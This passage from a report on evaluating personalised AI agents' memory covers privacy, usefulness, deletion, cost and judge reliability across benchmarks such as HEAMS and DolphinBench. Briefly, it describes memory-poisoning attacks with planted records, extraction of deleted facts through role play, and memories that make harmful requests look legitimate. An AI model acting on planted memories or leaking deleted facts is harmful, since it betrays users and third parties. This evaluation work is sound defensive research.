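*It Takes Two* (2026) presents SelfCI, a method that trains a model to protect private facts without withholding the necessary ones. During training, the model acts as its own teacher in two roles. One teacher sees explanations of why certain facts are appropriate to share, and the other sees explanations of why other facts should stay private. The model then learns to minimise

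λ × KL(π ‖ π_share) + (1 − λ) × KL(π ‖ π_withhold)

Here π is the model's probability distribution over the next word, and π_share and π_withhold are the two teachers' distributions. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and λ sets the weight given to each teacher. The best compromise is proportional to π_share^λ × π_withhold^(1−λ), which favours words to which both teachers assign high probability.

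This invented example is simplified by treating each whole message as a single choice. Maya's agent is writing to a hotel and can send only her dates, her dates and medication, or nothing. The first teacher gives these options probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the second gives 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. With λ = 0.5, the combined probabilities are 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, so the appropriate message, which contains only her dates, is more likely than under either teacher alone.

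The test has 73 requests, with five replies to each. A reply passes on privacy if it contains no forbidden fact, and on usefulness if it contains every required fact. These are the pass rates before and after training, in per cent:

| Model | Privacy | Usefulness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 → 83.6 | 68.2 → 62.2 | 23.3 → 53.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2 → 82.5 | 52.6 → 81.1 | 34.8 → 66.3 |
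| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 62.5 → 90.7 | 56.4 → 56.7 | 33.4 → 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 58.1 → 85.2 | 65.8 → 64.1 | 36.2 → 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 39.5 → 71.5 | 55.9 → 68.5 | 18.4 → 49.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 43.8 → 77.8 | 68.5 → 58.6 | 27.4 → 43.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.9 → 82.2 | 75.3 → 69.3 | 26.0 → 57.3 |

Privacy improved by 17 to 49 points. Usefulness rose for three models and fell for four, by up to 10 points. With only 73 requests, a change of one or two points may be noise, but the larger losses suggest that the remedy sometimes reduces usefulness.

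With λ = 0, Qwen3-4B Instruct protected more but omitted more of what the task needed, and with λ = 1 it did the reverse. Training with a balanced λ moved the model to a better set of trade-offs, and λ then determined its position within that set.

The improvement carried over only partly to other tests. On PrivacyLens, training reduced Qwen3-4B Instruct's leaks from 56.6% of cases to 47.1%, and the model stayed about as helpful as before. On CIMemories, its violations over 48 tasks fell from about 26% to under 5%. The paper reports no completeness score for CIMemories, so part of that gain may come from withholding more information.

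### Changing only the layout or the instructions

Hannoon and colleagues had a language model sort memories under eleven headings and let it add others where necessary. The headings change neither the model being tested nor the memories. The researchers combined this layout with different instructions about using memory and tested seven models on PersistBench.

In the table, "leakage" again means intrusions from an unrelated part of the user's life, and "missed" means failures to use a helpful memory. Lower values are better for both.

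| Instruction | Plain list: leakage | Plain list: missed | Headings: leakage | Headings: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.2% | 23.3% | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Based on the scoring criteria | 42.6% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 20.9% |
| Automatically optimised | 56.2% | 19.4% | 52.5% | 17.1% |
| Use memories only if clearly necessary | 28.1% | 31.6% | 25.4% | 30.7% |

For every instruction, headings did better than the plain list on both metrics, although some of the differences are under a point. The four versions with headings are all on the Pareto front, since none beats another on both metrics. Changing the instruction therefore mostly traded one metric for the other.

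A fixed set of headings worked less well, reducing leakage by 5.7 points and slightly increasing missed memories. Hannoon and colleagues found that sorting fails when a memory belongs to several areas or the model puts it in the wrong one. Headings also barely affected sycophancy, lowering the failure rate from 96.5% to about 95%.

The similarity filter from the same study is also on the front, because its leakage is one point lower than that of the best version with headings. But it misses more than twice as many useful memories, so being on the front doesn't by itself make a system a sensible choice.

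The effect of an instruction also varied greatly between models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with a plain list, the strictest instruction cut leakage from 64% to 4% but raised missed memories from 0% to 47%. The instruction based on the scoring criteria cut leakage to 34% and kept missed memories at 0%.

### Which conflicts are forced

A conflict comes from poor selection if the information that does the harm isn't needed for the benefit. This was true of the random codes, the unrelated memories in PersistBench and the outdated copies left after deletion. Removing them usually reduced the benefit only slightly when the system could tell them apart from useful information, but reduced it a lot when the system used a crude filter.

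In the SelfCI test, no fact is both required and forbidden, so a reply can always include every required fact and leave out every forbidden one. The trade-off seen when λ changes therefore reflects how often a small model fails to produce such a reply, and a better model might avoid it.

Conflicts seem unavoidable when the same fact or action causes both the benefit and the harm. The record of Maya's medication lets her agent warn her about wine, but it could also reveal the medication to anyone who gains access to the agent's memory. Choosing how quickly to revise involves a similar conflict when her behaviour changes without explanation, because the agent must risk a false update, risk missing a real change, or interrupt her to ask.

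Benchmarks that sort every fact into required or forbidden leave out such cases, so a remedy that reduces usefulness only slightly on those benchmarks may reduce it more here. An evaluator can tell the two kinds of conflict apart by giving the agent only the facts that a task needs and scoring it again. If the harm disappears and the agent remains as useful, it was selecting facts badly. If the harm remains, as it would with the record behind the wine warning, better selection can't remove it, and Maya should decide whether the warning justifies keeping the record.

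## What a balanced evaluation suite has to cover

An evaluator can find a conflict between two metrics only by scoring the same agent on both. Most benchmarks for personalised agents don't allow this because they test a single goal. In their survey, Xu and colleagues list 49 benchmarks with the goals that each one tests. A count of the entries gives these totals:

| Goal | Benchmarks that test it | Benchmarks that test it together with another goal |
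|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 45 | 20 |
| Adaptivity | 16 | 16 |
| Risk | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness | 3 | 3 |
| Generalisation | 1 | 1 |

Twenty benchmarks test two goals, one of which is always effectiveness, and none tests three. The four risk benchmarks (PENGUIN, PrivacyBench, AgentDAM and the one published with PSG-Agent) test only risk. A developer who made an agent more useful but less safe would therefore need two benchmarks to detect both changes, usually with different users, tasks and judges.

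The labels slightly understate the benchmarks' coverage. Elsewhere, the survey describes ConvoMem as a test of robustness and PersonaMem-v2, the successor to PersonaMem, as a test of generalisation, but its list of benchmarks omits those labels. PENGUIN also scores empathy and PrivacyBench also scores consistency, both of which count as effectiveness. With these corrections, two benchmarks would cover three goals and two would combine risk with effectiveness, but none would cover all five. Some later work, such as *LUNAR*, scores both personalisation and privacy for the same models.

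### Ten benchmarks and one agent

HEAMS is broader. Goel and colleagues at the Mila institute in Quebec released it in November 2026 with funding from Mozilla. It tests memory systems rather than complete assistants. Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system should itself handle deletion, limits on storage and protection against planted records. Several agents may share one memory, and if each had to provide these protections, the user's information would be only as safe as the agent with the weakest protections made it.

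The survey's goals leave out two of the five dimensions in HEAMS, user sovereignty and efficiency. User sovereignty is how far users can see, correct and delete what the system stores about them, and set rules for what it keeps and recalls. Efficiency is how many tokens and how much money, time and storage space the system uses.

| Dimension | Benchmarks | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | LoCoMo, LongMemEval, BEAM, STALE, Evo-Memory | Share of questions or tasks answered correctly |
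| Privacy | Contextual Integrity | Share of messages with an improper disclosure; share that are helpful |
| User sovereignty | Transparency; Editability and Erasability; Retention Policy | Accuracy of the system's account of what it stores; share of deletions and edits that work; obedience to storage rules |
| Security | MPBench | Share of planted memories that don't influence the answer |
| Efficiency | All ten | Tokens, cost and time |

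The agent always ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while the memory system changed. Three of the systems (Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG 2) came from other developers, and Goel and colleagues built a fourth, MilaMem, for the study. The "recent history" system simply gives the model as much of the latest conversation as fits. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Memory system | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM (longest) | STALE | Messages with a leak | Helpful messages without a leak | Deletions that worked |
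|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 6.8 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 33.2 | 0 |
| Recent history | 93.8 | 51.0 | 29.9 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 29.1 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 68.9 | 22.8 | 0 |
| Letta | 74.2 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 36.4 | 62.3 | 23.2 | 19 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 71.7 | 26.8 | 0 |
| MilaMem | 81.6 | 73.2 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 30.9 | 47 |

Recent history led on LoCoMo and STALE but did worst of the five memory systems on the longest BEAM conversations, probably because the older parts no longer fit. HippoRAG 2 led on all three lengths of BEAM. MilaMem led on LongMemEval by only two points, on 500 questions in a single run, so its lead may be due to chance. On Evo-Memory, which tests whether experience with earlier problems helps with new ones, no system beat the agent without memory by more than 1.4 points.

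The LoCoMo scores come from a lenient judge. It accepted an answer with one correct item from a list. It also accepted any date within 14 days of the right one, so an agent that remembered Maya's dinner as 13 days late would pass.

HippoRAG 2 produced helpful messages in 94.8% of the privacy cases but leaked something improper in 71.7%. In these tests, memory made more messages helpful, but it also added so many leaks that the agent without memory wrote messages that were both helpful and leak-free more often than any agent with memory.

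### Seeing, correcting and deleting

In the Transparency benchmark, the user asks what the agent has stored on a topic. A judge checks whether the answer is complete, gives the source and date of each record, and leaves out invented or unrelated details. With partial credit, the five memory systems scored between 65.9% and 84.0%, but only 35% to 58% of answers met every criterion. The agent without memory scored 35.2%, mostly for correctly reporting that it had no record and for not mentioning unrelated records, so a score near that level may mean very little.

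For deletions, the evaluator asks about the fact before and after the user's request:

genuine deletion rate = facts given correctly before the request and withheld after it / all deletion requests

Deletion tests need to check beforehand whether the agent can recall each fact. The agent without memory did not reveal 94 of the 100 "deleted" facts, but its genuine deletion rate was zero because it could almost never recall them in the first place.

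MilaMem's 47% means the agent stopped revealing the fact. The system hides the record from searches but keeps it in a log. Mem0's zero is partly a result of the test set-up. Mem0 can delete a record by its ID, but the HEAMS connection didn't give the agent that function.

No system succeeded on more than 3.7% of edits, but this figure makes the systems look worse than they are, because the questions concern facts that depend on the one the user changed. For example, if Maya corrects her office address, the test might ask which station is nearest to the office. An agent that stored the new address but still named the old station would fail, as would one that mentioned both stations.

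### What the systems cost

Systems that use few tokens when they answer can take a long time to prepare. On LongMemEval, answering from recent history used about 127,000 tokens per question and took under 3 seconds. Mem0 used about 1,800 tokens but took 813 seconds, and HippoRAG 2 took 1,533 seconds. Most of that time went on storing the conversations, so a user would wait less than this for a reply.

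The published token counts cover only the agent that answers, not the language models that some memory systems use to condense and organise their records, so they understate Mem0's total token use.

### Rules for storing and recalling

Goel and colleagues also added a layer of rules around MilaMem. On the privacy benchmark, a language model checked each record that MilaMem retrieved and withheld sensitive information unless the task clearly needed it and the recipient should have it. The share of messages with a leak fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, while the share of helpful messages fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%. Messages that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 30.9% to 46.0%, the highest figure in the study. Leaks fell more in healthcare messages (from 61.5% to 28.0%) than in messages to friends (from 69.6% to 53.6%).

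In the Retention Policy benchmark, the user forbids the system to store one category of facts, such as health. The test crosses 96 facts with 12 rules, so each fact is forbidden under one rule and allowed under the other eleven. With enforcement, MilaMem later recalled at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts, but it also lost 15.5% of the allowed ones, mostly on sensitive subjects. It rejected 62 of 88 allowed facts about government identity documents and 44 of 88 about health, but none about pets, travel or work. The filter seems to have responded to how sensitive a fact looked as well as to the user's rule. If Maya forbade her agent to store her travel plans, such a filter might also discard the note about her medication, and the agent could no longer warn her about wine.

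Against 360 planted memories, MilaMem gave these results:

| Rules in force | Attacks resisted | Attacks resisted, worst type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| On recall | 82.2% | 65.0% |
| On storage | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| On both | 88.6% | 68.3% |

Goel and colleagues wrote these rules while looking at examples from the same benchmark, so the rules may work less well against new attacks. The test also contained no harmless memories, so we can't tell from it how many legitimate records the rules would block. With any of the rules in force, the worst type of attack was "skill", in which the test question itself repeats the planted instruction, so some of those failures may have nothing to do with memory.

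Each of the three experiments used different rules, so the improvements in privacy, control and security come from different versions of MilaMem. No version with rules was tested on the performance benchmarks. A single version with all the rules might be safer still, or it might forget so much that few people would want it. Goel and colleagues also ran the attacks and the storage rules only on MilaMem, so the results don't show how the other systems compare.

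### What HEAMS leaves out

Goel and colleagues state which of their own requirements no benchmark in HEAMS tests:

- whether merging and summarising records helps with later tasks
- whether merging makes planted records look trustworthy, or gives the system a chance to catch them
- whether the system asks permission to store or recall something when the user requires it
- whether it obeys the user's own rules about recall
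- whether an attacker can get round the rules

HEAMS also covers only one user's private memory, in chat. It doesn't test agents that browse the web or operate a computer. Goel and colleagues haven't checked their LLM judges against human judgments, and they ran each configuration once.

HEAMS also does not test whether a personalised agent flatters users, narrows their choices, gives advice that is dangerous for a particular user, or treats different groups unequally.

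### One score or several

Goel and colleagues report their dimensions side by side and don't combine them. The argument for a combined score is that a developer has to pick one system, and doing so involves weighing privacy against usefulness, whether or not anyone writes the weighting down. A published formula at least lets others object to that weighting.

Economists and statisticians have argued for decades about whether to rank countries by a single index. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre set out both sides in the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). A single index is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators and makes progress easier to track. But it can hide a serious failing in one area, and people can reasonably disagree about how to weight the indicators.

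In the HEAMS results, the choice of benchmark matters more than the choice of weights. Suppose an evaluator combines LoCoMo accuracy, the share of messages without a leak and the share of deletions that worked. Recent history scores 93.8, 31.0 and 0, and MilaMem scores 81.6, 42.4 and 47. With equal weights, MilaMem wins by 57.0 to 41.6. Recent history wins only if accuracy gets more than about 70% of the weight and the other two metrics share the rest equally. If the evaluator measures accuracy with the longest BEAM conversations instead, MilaMem is ahead on all three metrics, so it wins whatever the weights.

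*BenchScope* (2026) reports the same pattern for 4,576 language models with scores on six general benchmarks. Weighting the benchmarks at random changed which model ranked first in 38% of trials, or in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. Swapping benchmarks in and out affected the ranking more. The model with the best combined score came 441st in mathematics, so it would be a poor choice for a maths tutor.

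Some rankings are stable when the weights in a combined score change. In *StoreBench* (2026), a test of agents that run an online shop, the top four models and the last one kept their places under three sets of weights. A combined score is fairly safe when the ranking is this stable, but the evaluator has to try other weights to find out whether it is. The ranking in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) was less stable, and two models swapped places when either of two benchmarks was left out. The paper recommends publishing the combined score with the separate results and a check of how much the ranking depends on the weights.

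For a personalised agent, the separate scores should come before any combined score. A developer who sees only that the combined score has fallen can't tell whether the agent now leaks more data or is just slower, which need different fixes. The combined score is useful later, for choosing among versions that meet the minimum requirements.

### A suite for Maya's agent

A small suite could use the tests below. The evaluator should run all of them on the same version of the agent with the same settings. Otherwise, the results could combine a low leakage rate from a cautious setting with a high usefulness score from a permissive one, even if no single configuration achieves both.

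| Test | Metric | Comparison | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic baseline | Absolute score and preference lift | The same request with and without Maya's information | The personalised reply is no better, or is better only because it is longer |
| Under- and over-personalisation | Share of relevant preferences applied; share of irrelevant ones left out | Dinner for Maya alone, and train times for a colleague | A steakhouse for Maya, or vegetarian tips with the timetable |
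| Changed preference | Missed updates and false updates | Her lasting acceptance of hybrid meetings, and one week online because of a cold | Every meeting stays online, or one week's exception becomes a rule |
| Missing fact | Invented details and needless questions | A dinner with no date on record, and one with the date in her calendar | The agent guesses the date, or asks for one it already has |
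| False fact | False claims corrected and true claims disputed | A wrong claim and a correct claim about the same menu | The agent accepts a "fully vegetarian" steakhouse, or argues with a correct claim |
| Leakage and over-secrecy | Both rates | The same fact in a message to colleagues and in a reply to Maya | Her medication appears in the invitation, or the agent withholds it from her |
| Safety | Hazards missed and needless warnings | A wine pairing for Maya, and for a user who takes no medicine | No warning for Maya, or a warning for everyone |
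| Deletion | Genuine deletion rate and share of other facts kept | The same history with and without a request to forget | A rephrased question brings the fact back, or unrelated facts disappear |
| Cost | Cost per completed task and median waiting time | The generic agent and other memory systems | Higher cost with no more tasks completed |
| Users and groups | Every metric for each user and group, with case numbers | The same request with one attribute changed | A good average that hides poor results for one group |
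| Judges | Agreement with people who rate independently | The judge's verdicts and those of the users themselves | The judge rewards needless mentions of Maya's details |
| Long run | Corrections per week, finished tasks and later benefit | Random assignment to a personalised or generic agent | High ratings in the first week but no fewer corrections in the eighth |

Most rows pair a case where the agent should act with one where it shouldn't, and the evaluator should report a score for each kind of case, not just the average.

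Testing the changed preference requires the conditions Qian and colleagues set out, including replaying the same change on users with different stored histories. One version of Maya might have used the agent for a week, while another might have used it for two years and have a saved procedure for arranging meetings.

The safety row also needs a second pair, because harmless memories can make a bad request look acceptable. Suppose the agent knows that Maya manages her team's computer accounts, and she asks it to read a colleague's private mailbox. It should refuse with or without that memory. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* found that such memories made agents less safe, but it tested only single text replies. An agent with access to mailboxes could carry out the harmful request, so Maya's evaluator should include tools in the test.

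### Checking that a test needs memory

A generic agent can pass some tests of personalisation by luck. For instance, if most restaurants near Maya's office are vegetarian, a suitable booking doesn't show that the agent considered her diet.

*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) addresses this by running every test with and without the relevant messages. The agent must pass twice with them and fail twice without them, or the test is revised or thrown out. In one of the 600 tests, the user says, "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." Months before, the user had mentioned a favourite café for early mornings. The request names no café and doesn't hint that a preference exists, so the agent has to realise by itself that it should look. It wouldn't have to do so if the user asked, "Which café do I like?"

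This check suits only tests in which Maya's information should change the result. In the train-times test, the right answer is the same with or without her profile, so the evaluator should discard a case if the generic agent gets it wrong. The check may also favour the model used to run it. Rathi and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna, so this model can solve every test when it has the right messages, which may explain part of its lead over the other models they tested.

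### Testing deletion

Asking the agent whether it has forgotten something is a poor test, since it may say yes and still have the record. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, wrote 50 long invented conversations that contain 135 requests to forget. Each conversation has a control copy in which small talk replaces the requests. Maya's evaluator could follow the same steps:

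1. In the control copy, ask for the name of her medication, to make sure that the agent stores it.
2. In the other copy, ask the same question after her request to forget.
3. Ask about unrelated facts, such as her diet.
4. Tell the agent about a new medicine and check that it can still learn one.
5. Try to extract the old name through role play, guesses and indirect questions.

These are some of the results with GPT-5.6-Luna, in per cent:

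| System | Stored the fact | Forgot it on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no memory system | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| A-Mem | 80.4 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.7 |
| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |

LangMem forgot facts on request most often, but it could answer only a fifth of the questions about unrelated facts. It had probably never stored some of those facts, and it had deleted others by mistake, including a user's street address. When a user replaced a fact instead of deleting it, the stronger models usually gave the new value, but attempts to extract the old value often succeeded.

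No system answered every question correctly for more than 1.5% of the requests. Requests average about 15 questions, so even a system that answered each one correctly 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 21% of requests. The low scores on individual questions are therefore better evidence that deletion fails.

Xie and colleagues also multiply the measures of forgetting and continued usefulness into a single score, so a system that deletes everything scores zero. The model with the full history scored 23.1 out of 100, although it had not handled any request correctly throughout. A developer who saw only the 23.1 might think nearly a quarter of deletions work.

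A fact can also survive outside conversations. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) considers facts that remain in a model's weights or that the agent can look up again with its tools. If Maya's pharmacy has emailed her a receipt, her agent could learn the name of the medicine again from that email. The evaluator should repeat the questions after the agent has used her mailbox and calendar. Maya should also be able to say whether her request covers the receipt.

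### What an extra correct task costs

Rathi and colleagues require every result to include accuracy, total cost and median waiting time. They work for Mem0, one of the companies whose products they tested. These are their results for one agent with GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Memory system | Tasks completed | Total cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in memory | 65.7% | $61 | 44 s |
| Mem0 | 70.7% | $96 | 38 s |
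| Hindsight | 69.5% | $85 | 55 s |
| Honcho | 68.5% | $143 | 45 s |
| Supermemory | 59.2% | $346 | 53 s |

The average cost per completed task is 16 cents with built-in memory and 23 cents with Mem0. The cost of each additional success is more useful for deciding whether to switch. Mem0 completed 30 more tasks for $34.73 more, or about $1.16 per additional task. That is cheap for avoiding a restaurant where Maya can't eat, but perhaps not for choosing her usual café.

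Supermemory's own processing accounted for $282 of its $346 cost. The token counts in HEAMS don't include this kind of cost. The most expensive agent in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 with Mem0, cost $1,831 and completed 32.3% of the tasks.

Such prices go out of date quickly. *Evaluating Memanto on DolphinBench for AI Agents* (2026) reports 83.8% of tasks completed for $10.86, with a median time of 15 seconds. That test used the newer GPT-6-Luna, so the gain may come from the model, the memory system or both. To tell which, an evaluator would have to run the older memory systems with the newer model.

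### Judges and real users

Changing a judge's instructions can change a score as much as improving the agent would. Rathi and colleagues cite an audit in which one judge accepted about 63% of on-topic but deliberately wrong answers. Maya's evaluator can avoid judges for anything a program can check, such as a booking date or whether a message contains a medicine's name.

Where the suite needs a judge, people should rate a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Xie and colleagues found 98% agreement on 100 items, but they were checking whether a reply contained a deleted fact, which is easy to judge. Agreement will be lower on whether a reply gave Maya's diet the right weight. The sample should include planted mistakes of both kinds, as PersEvalBench does, so that the evaluator learns which kind the judge misses.

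Xu and colleagues call for long studies with real users, because users simulated by language models tend to resemble one another. Early ratings can also mislead, as they did in the four-week trial of warm chatbots by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues. A study lasting two or three months would give some preferences time to change and let the evaluator count how often people correct the agent, delete a record or turn personalisation off.

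Participants in such a study should be able to see and delete their records and leave at any time. Their consent doesn't cover the people they write to. Maya may agree to test an agent that sometimes leaks secrets, but her colleagues haven't agreed to have theirs shared. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can score the agent's unedited draft and have Maya approve each message before it goes out.

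### Which floors are value judgements

A personalised agent must at least do better than its generic version, or Maya has no reason to let it store anything. A deletion test must first confirm that the agent had stored the fact, because otherwise it can't show that the deletion worked.

Other floors depend on what people value, and no experiment can set them:

- how often the agent may reveal a diagnosis, and whether any gain in usefulness could make up for it
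- how many needless warnings are acceptable for each hazard the agent catches
- how many questions it may ask to avoid one wrong guess
- how large a gap between groups is tolerable
- how much more each extra success may cost

Experiments can measure how much a stricter floor would lower performance on other metrics. In HEAMS, halving the leaks reduced helpfulness by about five points, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to accept that. Maya should be able to relax a floor that protects only her, for example by letting the agent tell restaurants about her medication, but not one that protects a colleague.

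The number of test cases also limits which floors an evaluator can check. If 300 independent invitations contain no leak, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the leakage rate is below 1%. Checking a floor of 0.1% would take about 3,000 invitations without a leak, and more if many come from the same few users. Leaks add up even at a low rate, so a small suite can rule out an agent that leaks often but can't show that an agent is safe enough for years of use.
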